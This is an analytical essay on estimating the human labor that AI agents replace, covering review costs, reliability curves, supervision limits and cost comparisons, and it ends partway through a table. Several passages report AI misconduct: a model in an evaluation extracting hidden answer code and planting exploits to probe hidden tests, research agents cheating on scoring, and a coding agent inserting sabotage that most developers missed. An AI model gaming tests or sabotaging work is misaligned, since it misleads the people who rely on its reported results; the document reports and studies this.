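Suppose the reviewer in the example misses a fifth of the wrong results, or one task in ten. If each miss takes 12 hours to sort out, the average saving falls from 60 minutes to 12 minutes, and if each takes 14 hours, it falls to zero.

The formula subtracts *H* from *D* because a reviewer who misses an error doesn't redo the task. If *D* is less than *H*, careless reviewing therefore seems to save time. This apparent saving isn't replaced labor, because the firm is getting a worse product.

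If nobody checks the output, *r* is zero, *m* is one, and the saving is *H* − (1 − *p*)*D*. To save any time, the agent then has to succeed more than 90 percent of the time if a mistake wastes ten times as many hours as the task takes, and more than 99 percent if it wastes a hundred times as many.

### Trying again

A person can also have the agent retry a failed task. If each attempt had the same chance of success regardless of earlier failures, a second attempt would raise the saving in the four-hour example from 1 hour to 1.5 hours, and a third to 1.75 hours.

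An agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of a model's runs of a task had the same outcome 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent.

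Suppose the four-hour tasks divide into thirds in the same way, with even odds on the mixed third. Two thirds of the tasks that fail on the first attempt are then ones the agent can't do, so a second attempt succeeds only one time in six. It saves 40 minutes of work on average but takes an hour to check. The firm would do better to identify the tasks its agent can't do and stop assigning them, which would raise the average saving across all tasks from 60 minutes to 80.

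### OpenAI's calculation for professional work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, made essentially the same calculation for OpenAI's test of professional work, counting both the model's running time and the reviewer's time. Across 220 tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 minutes to review a model's version. For *p*, the researchers used the win rate, which is how often expert graders preferred the model's work to a human professional's in blind comparisons.

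| Model | Win rate | Speed-up without review | Speed-up with one attempt | Speed-up with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as the experts. Including the time for review and rework, using it would have saved them about 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours. Using GPT-4o would have added an hour to the task, and retrying would have added more, because the experts would have had to review and reject most of its attempts.

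These results are from October 2025, and developers have since replaced all four models. The maximum speedup depends less on the model. If review still took 109 minutes, experts would work at most 3.7 times as fast, even with a model that won every comparison.

The estimate of time saved with GPT-5 depends heavily on what counts as success. An expert who redid every losing result would throw away a lot of usable work, since other experts who rated a sample of GPT-5's losses called only about 29 percent of them bad or catastrophic. If people kept everything else, about 82 percent of GPT-5's results would be usable, and the saving would be over three and a half hours instead of 44 minutes. Being usable is a lower standard than matching a professional, so not all of that larger saving counts as replaced labor.

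The result also depends on the time estimates. Patwardhan and colleagues elsewhere give 9.5 hours as the average length of the same 220 tasks, which would raise the 44 minutes to almost two hours. They also suggest that their calculation for repeated attempts is too harsh, because a professional would improve the instructions after each failure and get quicker at reviewing. But the calculation also leaves out the harm from catastrophic errors. Experts rated roughly 3 percent of GPT-5's losses as catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

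### Higher reliability means shorter tasks

An employer who can't afford to check everything needs an agent that rarely fails, and so needs to know its time horizon at a success rate well above the usual 50 percent. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work out the horizon at other rates. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, measured by the time a person would need. If *h* is the 50 percent horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

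0.5^(*t* ÷ *h*)

If a long task is a chain of steps and failing any one of them ruins the whole task, an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work would have a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. Its 80 percent horizon, the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time, would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. The 90 percent horizon would be about a seventh of the 50 percent horizon, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth.

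Hamilton (2026) tested this by fitting a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change with the length of the task:

0.5^((*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's model. The estimates for AI agents clustered around 0.6, so the failure rate per minute was lower on longer tasks. For people, *k* was about 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and gave up his earlier hypothesis.

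The choice of curve makes a large difference at high reliability. For a model with a 16-hour horizon, the longest tasks it could do at each success rate would be:

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 5 minutes |

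All three curves put the 99 percent horizon far below 16 hours, but the longest estimate is about 17 times the shortest. Ord notes that the data are insufficient to determine whether the Weibull curve or METR's is right, and that the two curves' 99 percent horizons differed by a factor of 20 in Hamilton's comparison. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

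Zhao disputes what Hamilton's result shows about how agents fail. Suppose half the tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard, and the failure rate is constant within each half. The agent fails most of the long, hard tasks, so nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the easy half. The combined success curve then flattens as tasks get longer, which makes the agent appear to become more reliable the longer it works. Zhao proves that curves like the ones people fit to METR's data can't rule out a failure rate that rises during a task.

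Repeated runs of the same task contain more information, and Zhao used them to look for falling failure rates in METR's data. No model clearly had a falling rate. In METR's older data, the five most capable models seemed to have rising rates, as they would if errors compounded, but in the newer data the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. All of this assumes, among other things, that a long task is like a short one continued, and checking that would require testing the same task at several lengths. An employer deciding whether to let an agent work without review would learn more from its failure record on the tasks it will be doing than from any of these curves.

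### Scoring a model that cheats

A success rate also depends on how the evaluator scores cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden method. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

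| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

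METR's standard practice of counting cheating as failure is the most sensible of the three for estimating labor, because someone who asks for a working program gets nothing useful from an agent that has found the answer key. The 11.3 hours could still understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat.

Cheating also slows review, because the reviewer has to check how the agent reached a result as well as the result itself. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, then has several people check them. An employer who only ran the tests would count the cheating attempts as successes.

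### Code that passes its tests

Work can pass a test honestly and still be unusable. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) that addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified and had passed its automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change, and they approved only 68 percent of the human-written ones. Measured against that baseline, about half of the AI-written changes were not good enough to merge.

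An estimate of replaced labor is very sensitive to a difference like this. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 percent of four-hour tasks, and each result takes an hour to review. The formula gives a saving of 1.4 hours per task. If only half of the passing changes are acceptable, *p* falls to 0.3 and the saving falls to 0.2 hours. Halving the success rate removes six sevenths of the saving because each review still takes an hour.

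That probably overstates the loss. Maintainers rejected many of the changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, problems that are quicker to fix than a wrong solution. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would usually revise the work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and newer models may do better.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

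In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

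AI may have caused less of the increase than this suggests. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate was that AI use raised output by 46 percent. Two stricter methods gave increases of about 14 and 18 percent, and the 18 percent estimate was not statistically significant. The researchers think the stricter methods understate an effect that grows with experience, but the size of the effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI.

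The developers do not seem to have gamed the target by splitting up their work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and bug fixes and new features grew faster than routine changes. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold across the company while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share with automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. These shares imply that pull requests with a written human comment went from about 8 to 9 per developer each month, while those that no person reviewed went from about 2 to 14.

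The company therefore kept *r* low partly by having people check less. This could have let more errors through, but the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't rule out slower damage, since He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

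More code doesn't mean proportionally more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. A developer using AI would therefore count as up to 2.8 developers when measured by coding activity, but 1.3 when measured by releases.

### Research papers and freelance projects

Agents can do much of the work on a long project and still fail to achieve its purpose. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers that human authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments, to write its own paper. The human authors then graded the agents' work.

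The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested ideas similar to the authors' own on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as findings. Both dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same problems appeared.

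Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the study illustrates how credited hours depend on the unit of work. Someone crediting the agents task by task could count many hours of programming, but someone crediting only finished papers would count zero and would have to subtract the days that Kirgis and colleagues say such expert grading takes.

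Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, found a similar problem with complete freelance projects in fields such as design and architecture. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of the projects, which had taken freelancers about 29 hours on average. If the agent was as likely to succeed on long projects as on short ones, a client would have saved time only if checking each result took less than 43 minutes on average. Agents have improved a great deal since October 2025, so that score is a poor guide to what they can do now.

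### Klarna's 700 agents

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna said that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service conversations in its first month, two thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents.

Dividing the conversations by 700 gives about 3,300 per agent a month, or 19 an hour. Klarna said customers used to need 11 minutes to resolve a problem, so a human agent would have to handle three or four chats at once to keep that pace, which is plausible. The 700 figure is a reasonable estimate of credited hours if the assistant's answers were as good as a person's.

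In customer service, the customer does most of the checking. This makes *r* very small for the company but missed errors hard to count. Klarna reported that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 percent, which suggests that the answers were resolving customers' problems, but some of the drop could also come from customers who gave up.

In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost, which had lowered quality. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. It kept the assistant, which suggests that the AI had done some useful work, but the figure of 700 overstated how much labor it had replaced, at least by the standard of service that Klarna later wanted.

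### Letting software do the checking

The obvious reply to all these review costs is that software can do the checking too. Suppose automated tests catch a share *c* of an agent's wrong results before anyone looks at them. The person then reviews only what passes, and the saving becomes

*pH* − *r*(1 − (1 − *p*)*c*)

In the four-hour example, tests that caught half the failures would raise the saving from 60 minutes to 75. Tests that caught all of them would raise it to 90, or to 120 if people trusted the tests enough to stop reviewing.

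Software tests are better at rejecting bad work than at approving good work. In a small check by METR, maintainers found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix on only 1 of 27 issues. A firm could therefore discard work that fails such tests without losing much good work, but someone would still have to read what passes. The test suite for the port of Bun had over a million checks and still missed 19 faults.

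Automated grading is less reliable when a task has no exact answer. The automated grader for GDPval agreed with human experts 66 percent of the time, only five points below the 71 percent rate at which the experts agreed with one another. Such a grader can help choose among several drafts, but it can't certify that a legal memo is right when two lawyers would often disagree about which memo is better.

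Agents can also check their own work for visible defects. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, which disappeared when Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to convert its documents to images and inspect them. The share of its slide decks with serious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 percent. A reviewer would have spotted most of these defects quickly, so removing them probably saves less time than the percentages suggest.

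An agent may be unable to fix the faults that a reviewer finds. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents received AI reviews of their papers over dozens of rounds of revision. The reviews raised many of the faults that the human authors later found, and the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The reviews could still have saved the authors some time, because they wouldn't need to spend days grading a paper that an automated reviewer had correctly rejected.

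## The human time spent directing agents

People who use agents also spend time choosing and describing tasks, answering questions, redirecting the agents and combining the results. The earlier formula for the saving per task, *pH* − *r*, omits this time. The most widely quoted figures on agent use also omit it, since they measure only how long agents run or how many are running.

### OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays

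OpenAI got its figure of 3.1 by adding up the hours that agents ran for its research organization, dividing by eight to convert them to workdays, and comparing the total with the workdays of its staff. Jungco calculates that this equals 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human workday.

Over a 40-hour week, that is 124 agent-hours per person. A single agent running nonstop would run for 168 hours a week, so each person had less than one agent running at a time, averaged over the whole week. If the agents ran only during office hours, each person had about three. The same ratio could describe a researcher who directs three agents all day or one who starts a long job before going home.

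The ratio is also an average over people who work very differently. OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of the research organization, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Heavy users spent more than ten times as much on agents as the median researcher.

It is unclear whether the 3.1 figure includes subagents, as OpenAI's count of simultaneous agents does. Jungco reports that it does, but relies on another outlet. If subagents count, a researcher can add four agent-hours in one hour with a single instruction, by launching one agent that starts three others.

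Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked, so the ratio of agent hours to researcher hours at least tripled over the summer. Nobody has shown that research output also tripled. Monitoring runs was among the uses that grew most during the year, and an agent may spend hours watching an experiment that would have taken as long without it. High-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

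Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, still treated the figure as a measure of output, writing in Fortune that the agents produce "more than three days of research output" for every day the researchers work. The 3.1 would mean 3.1 extra researchers only if an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a researcher's time and the agents needed no direction. OpenAI doesn't claim that either condition holds, and its data on interventions show that the agents do need direction.

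### How often people step in

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. The company excluded tasks whose outcomes were unknown or uncertain and grouped the rest by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. Over six months, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Those hours are the estimated time for a person, though Kahn describes them as the time the agents took.

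An intervention rate does not measure how much time people spent helping. Suppose agents are credited with 600 hours for successfully completing 100 six-hour tasks, and they needed help on half of them. People would have spent about 8 hours helping if each of those 50 tasks took ten minutes of their time, and 100 hours if each took two hours. The intervention rate is the same in both cases, and in both the agents may have failed without the help.

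People often intervene only briefly on smaller jobs. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) reports that people did not intervene in 58 percent of the pull requests by Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, and that 62 percent of those were merged. About 36 percent of all the pull requests were therefore merged without intervention. When people and the agent went back and forth, the median was two interventions, though some pull requests took 25. Pull requests with human help were merged more often, perhaps partly because developers don't help with ones they think are hopeless.

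Counting interventions also misses the time people spend watching an agent without stepping in. In a survey of developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reason for stepping in, which 65 percent gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. About half had intervened because the agent changed more than they had asked for.

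### Counting agents

In June 2026, the heaviest 1 percent of daily Codex users at OpenAI regularly used more than 60 agent-hours a day, spread over several agents at once. Sixty agent-hours equals 7.5 eight-hour workdays, or two and a half agents running around the clock. Nobody could follow that much work closely, so these users must leave most of it unattended or have other agents monitor it.

A count of running agents is even less informative than a total of hours. If a company has 30,000 agents running at once, some may be writing software while others wait for a test to finish or for a person to answer a question. The company can also double the count by splitting each job between two agents, even if the work gets done no sooner.

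Listing agents as staff has the same defect. Employees have contracted hours and usually hold one job at a time, but an agent can exist for four minutes or four weeks, and the firm decides whether a program with ten subagents counts as one worker or eleven. Adding agents to the human headcount therefore gives a total with no consistent unit. A firm that wants to show how its work is organized would do better to list which tasks agents handle and which employee is responsible for each.

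The ratio of agent activity to human instructions is more informative, though it is still a count of activity. *Codified Context* (2026) records 283 sessions on a complex software project over 70 days, with 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 turns that agents took on their own, about six per prompt. More than 80 percent of the prompts had 100 words or fewer, which would take about two minutes or less to type, though deciding what to type presumably took longer.

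### How many agents one person can direct

Robotics researchers faced this question two decades ago, when they wanted one operator to control several robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, called the number of robots a person can handle the fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps making acceptable progress without attention, and on interaction time, which is how long the person needs to get it going again:

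agents per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

One person can direct seven agents if each can work unattended for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. In each 35-minute cycle, the person spends 5 minutes on each agent while the other six run.

The result is sensitive to both numbers. In the second row below, the agent has to ask a question halfway through. In the third, the person spends five minutes recalling what the agent was doing before helping it. In the last, the person watches the agent for half of its run.

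| Situation | Minutes unattended | Minutes of attention | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 30 | 5 | 7 |
| Question halfway through | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Lost context | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| Question and lost context | 15 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Watching half the run | 15 | 20 | 1.75 |

Olsen and Goodrich thought that regaining context was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. Regaining context also gets harder as the number of robots rises, because there is more to remember about each. Better robots therefore raise fan-out by less than one would calculate from the formula by holding interaction time fixed.

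Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots searching a maze. Students raced to find ten targets with 18 robots, for cash prizes. Earlier volunteers, who were paid whatever they did, had often not tried very hard. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion:

| Robot | Cluttered maze | Less cluttered maze | Cluttered maze, small screen |
|---|---|---|---|
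| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Plans a route around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

The smarter robots made the most difference, but even the best robots' fan-out ranged from four to nine, depending on the maze and the screen. A figure for agents per person is likewise meaningless unless the task and the tools are specified.

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time by leaving the robots alone until they got stuck. The resulting times were too long, because real users redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it short assignments because they didn't trust it. The same probably applies to agents. A model may be able to complete an eight-hour task by itself, but the person responsible may still check on it every half hour. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the autonomy that developers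 gave their agents varied much more between developers than between kinds of work.

### Waiting for attention

The formula also assumes that agents need help one at a time, at evenly spaced moments. In practice, two may need help while the person is busy with a third. If the 30 minutes and the 5 minutes are only averages, and the actual times vary randomly (exponentially, in the usual queueing model), a person with seven agents will have about 4.9 running instead of six. On average 1.3 agents are waiting for help, even though the person is idle 19 percent of the time. Adding three more agents raises the number running only to 5.7, because an average of 3.3 are now waiting, though a count of "ten agents" would still include them.

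Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added such delays to a model of how many drones one operator can control, and the predicted number fell by up to 67 percent. The largest source of delay was loss of situation awareness, when the operator doesn't realize that a drone needs help. Even in a highly automated system, in which the operator only handled exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36 percent. The same reductions would cut the seven agents to 2.3 and 4.5. Failing to notice a stuck coding agent wastes its time in the same way, although the agent usually just sits idle, whereas a neglected drone can crash.

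Fan-out also doesn't measure how much gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down can increase its neglect time. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of their simplest robot, fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9 because the robot hit obstacles sooner. If every task takes five minutes of attention, a person can direct at most 12 tasks an hour. Reaching that limit takes seven agents if each then works for 30 minutes per task, and four if each works for 15. The output is the same, although the slower arrangement uses nearly twice as many agents and twice the running time. Faster agents therefore save computing hardware or elapsed time, but the person can get through more work only if each task needs less of their attention.

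### Developers with several sessions open

The most detailed evidence on people directing several coding agents at once comes from *ParallelPilot*, for which Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers inside Microsoft's research organization. All 14 regularly ran several AI sessions at once, and eight usually ran three. Their maximums ranged from three to eight, though one also described handing small, isolated issues to 20 cloud sessions. The participants were enthusiasts, and half were research interns, so typical developers may well manage fewer.

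Participants mostly opened a second session because they were tired of waiting for the first. One with five or six running reported "pretty much always answering questions" or redirecting agents. Every participant said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took effort. They forgot what they had asked for in another window, or came back to find an agent had been waiting for an answer. One said that after running overlapping tasks in the same code, reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

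Reading everything the agents write is too slow to be much of a solution. Long and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic of about 3,200 words for a single user task, which would take more than 13 minutes to read at the average speed of 238 words a minute. Developers skim instead, which is risky. Long and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 94 percent of more than 100 developers failed to notice that their coding agent had inserted sabotage.

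Better tools can reduce the burden of directing agents. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that plans which tasks can run side by side, records what each agent has done and flags the ones that need a person. In a test on short coding tasks, 16 developers finished 63 percent more tickets (small assigned jobs) per unit of time with the dashboard than without it. At their busiest, they also supervised one more agent on average. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. So the dashboard mostly reduced the effort of finding out which agent needed help, while deciding what to tell it remained about as hard as before.

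### Agents that manage agents

One way around the limit is to have one agent direct the others, so that the person deals only with that agent. People already commonly use coding agents this way. Anthropic sorted Claude Code sessions into nine kinds of work, one of which includes orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines.

Communication between agents costs tokens, because each message becomes part of the recipient's history and the agent rereads it on every later turn. Take the earlier example of an agent that starts with 10,000 tokens, writes 500 per turn and gets 1,500 back from its tools. Let each agent work for ten turns. In one arrangement, every agent also sends a 500-token update to all the others each turn. In another, it sends the update only to a manager, which sends back a 500-token reply. The totals, in millions of tokens, are:

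| Working agents | No messages | Updates to everyone | Updates through a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.78 | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 4.25 | 3.05 |
| 30 | 5.85 | 26.25 | 8.95 |

With four agents, the manager doesn't save enough tokens to justify the ones it uses. With 30, it keeps the total to about a third of what the agents would use if they sent updates to everyone, for the reason Brooks gave about pairs of workers. But by the end of the tenth turn, the manager's history reaches 310,000 tokens, more than the 262,000 in the earlier long-context examples. The manager then has to summarize its history and may lose something important, or the firm has to add a second layer of managers. Much of the extra text is cached rereading, which is cheap, so the bill rises by less than the token total. A worker count based on total tokens would still rise by the full amount, and the firm's agents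 would appear to do 50 percent more work because they talk to a manager.

Dividing the work also creates new ways to fail. If a manager splits a job into ten parts that must all be right, and each has a 95 percent chance of being right, the job succeeds only about 60 percent of the time. A manager that misunderstands the goal passes the mistake on to every agent below it. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) cites a tool called MAST that sorts the failures in thousands of multi-agent runs into fourteen types.

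The quality of coordination makes a large difference. Long and colleagues cite a comparison in which parallel coding tools that were better at finding dependencies between tasks passed 14 percent more tests, finished 2.1 times as fast and cost 35 percent less. They also cite a project where four agents took half the time of working through the tasks one at a time, so each agent contributed half of what a count of agents would imply.

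Adding more agents does not help with some jobs. Long and colleagues illustrate their dashboard with a developer who has five tasks, two of which cannot start until other tasks are finished. Three agents can do them in two rounds, and a fourth would have nothing useful to do. How far research can be divided this way is a separate, harder question.

### Reporting a net figure

A net figure starts from the hours people would have spent on the work anyway and subtracts what they spent on the agents. Adding directing time to the earlier formula gives the saving per task:

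*pH* − *r* − *d* − *S* ÷ *n*

Here *d* is the time a person spends assigning, steering and combining the work for one task, *S* is the time spent on one-time set-up, and *n* is the number of tasks that use that set-up. In the earlier example of the four-hour task, the saving after checking was an hour. Suppose directing the agent takes 20 minutes, and the firm spent 60 hours on set-up that serves 300 tasks. The set-up then adds 12 minutes per task, and the saving falls to 28 minutes. With fewer than 90 tasks, the firm would lose time.

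Set-up time should be counted separately from routine direction because it doesn't recur with every task. *MatHarness* (2026), which describes an AI system for research in computational materials science, divides human intervention into building the system's capabilities, such as writing a rule that stops it from shutting down other people's programs, and the oversight that every run needs. It treats oversight as the true measure of the system's autonomy, since a rule has to be written only once. That is fair for a system in steady use, but a firm that changes its model or software every few months may have to redo some of the set-up, and should then spread those hours over fewer tasks.

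A company could report all this in a few lines. A hypothetical month might look like this:

| | Hours |
|---|---|
| Agents' running time | 24,800 |
| Credited hours, for work the staff would have done anyway | 3,000 |
| Assigning, steering and combining | −900 |
| Checking and repairing | −700 |
| Share of set-up | −100 |
| Net saving | 1,300 |

At 174 working hours a month, the running time equals more than 140 full-time employees and the net saving equals about 7.5.

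The 900 hours are the hardest entry to measure. Software can log when a person types, but as Olsen and Goodrich observed, most of the effort is mental, and a log can't show whether someone is thinking about an agent. A firm can avoid this problem by comparing whole jobs. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* recommends comparing fully automated work with human work and with a mixture of the two, while tracking how often the agents turn to people and how long everything takes. If similar teams do similar jobs to the same standard with and without agents, the firm can calculate the net saving from the difference in their total hours, without timing each interruption.

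## Comparing AI and human labor by cost

Companies usually know what they spend on AI much more precisely than how many hours it saves them. This makes it tempting to convert the spending directly into workers:

AI workers = AI spending per day ÷ one worker's daily pay

The result is the number of people the company could have hired for the same money. It measures spending, not output. If researchers earn $150 an hour and work eight hours a day, a firm that spends $1,200 a day on agents has the equivalent of one researcher, even if the agents fail every task. If the firm then switches to a model that does the same work for $600, it has the equivalent of half a researcher.

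Spending is at best indirect evidence of output. A careful firm would not pay $1,200 for agents unless it expected to get at least that much value from them, but it may get far more. The employees who run agents also rarely pay for them, and tokenmaxxing shows that they may use more tokens than their work needs when their employer rewards use.

01.me divides AI revenue by the price of AI output instead of a human wage. The post estimates that AI providers earn about $90 billion a year, or $7.5 billion a month, and divides the monthly figure by the "monthly salary" of a digital employee, which is the price of the 57.6 million tokens it writes in a month. At $10 per million tokens, the salary is $576 and the revenue pays for 13 million digital employees. At $25 per million tokens, it pays for 5.2 million. This method is an estimate of tokens, since it divides revenue by a token price, and it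 treats all the revenue as payment for written tokens.

### What an hour of AI work costs

In October 2025, Denain and colleagues compared the cost of an hour of debugging by a software engineer, who might be paid $50 to $100, and by GPT-5, which would cost $1 to $10. The GPT-5 figure is the price of its output on METR's one-hour tasks, at $10 per million tokens. The AI is therefore 5 to 100 times cheaper if it succeeds.

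That calculation leaves out the text the model reads, which can make up most of the bill. Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes METR's figures for RE-Bench, where agents used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens in an eight-hour run. The run cost about $123, or $15 an hour, while METR paid its human experts about $1,855. At $10 per million tokens, the output alone would have cost about $5.

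Research agents also need chips for their experiments. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report the cost of the Anthropic experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days, for a total of 800 hours. This cost roughly $18,000, or about $22 an hour, which Anthropic says covers both tokens and model training.

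At $150 an hour, $18,000 would pay for 120 hours of a researcher's time. The two researchers used for comparison spent seven days on the problem, or a combined 112 hours if they worked eight-hour days. The two efforts are therefore almost equal when converted at this wage, although the agents closed about four times as much of the performance gap.

The agents' advantage may be smaller than that suggests. The researchers were tuning four existing methods, while the agents could submit as many solutions as they liked for scoring and sometimes found ways to cheat. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on a production model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The $18,000 also doesn't include the time people spent choosing the problem and building a test that was hard to cheat on.

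In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. The $4 covers only inference, and each method the agents tried also needed about 30 minutes of training on an Nvidia H200 chip, so the figure does not mean that agents had become five times cheaper since the earlier experiment.

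On average, the agents beat the best human ideas after six hours. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which would cost $1,200, but they could not revise it after seeing the results. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result mainly as evidence for dividing the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining the promising methods agents find.

### List prices are not costs

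OpenAI says that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and its 90th-percentile researcher more than $7,000. Tunguz reads the company's chart as showing a median of $14 a day in late March.

Fortune (2026) described the $600 as "computing costs", but OpenAI calculated it using the API prices it charges outside developers. Those prices can include a profit margin, so running the agents may cost OpenAI much less. The list price is still a fair measure of what OpenAI gave up if it could have sold the same capacity to customers, but if the chips would otherwise have been idle, it gave up little more than the electricity.

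Outside customers also often pay less than the list price. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) points to discounts for cached text, work that can wait, and large contracts, most of which are not public. One model in Zhu's data had three different prices on its release day, depending on where customers bought it.

List prices can also change suddenly. Willison (2026) reported in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent on July 30, 2026. A firm that had been using $7,000 of Luna a day could then buy the same tokens for $1,400. Under the wage conversion, its count of AI workers would fall by four fifths, even though its agents were doing the same work.

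### Converting $7,000 a day

Suppose a researcher's agents use $7,000 of inference in a day. A human researcher paid $150 an hour earns $1,200 in an eight-hour day, so the inference costs as much as 5.8 human researchers. The median OpenAI researcher uses $600 of inference a day, which is half of one human researcher's daily pay at that rate.

Converting the $7,000 by tokens or by successful tasks requires more assumptions. Suppose the agents pay an average of $1 per million tokens and read 300 tokens for each one they write, as SemiAnalysis's agents did, and that 340,000 written tokens equal an hour of human work. Suppose also that they succeed at four of the ten tasks they attempt, each of which would take a person a full day.

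| Basis | Calculation | Worker-days |
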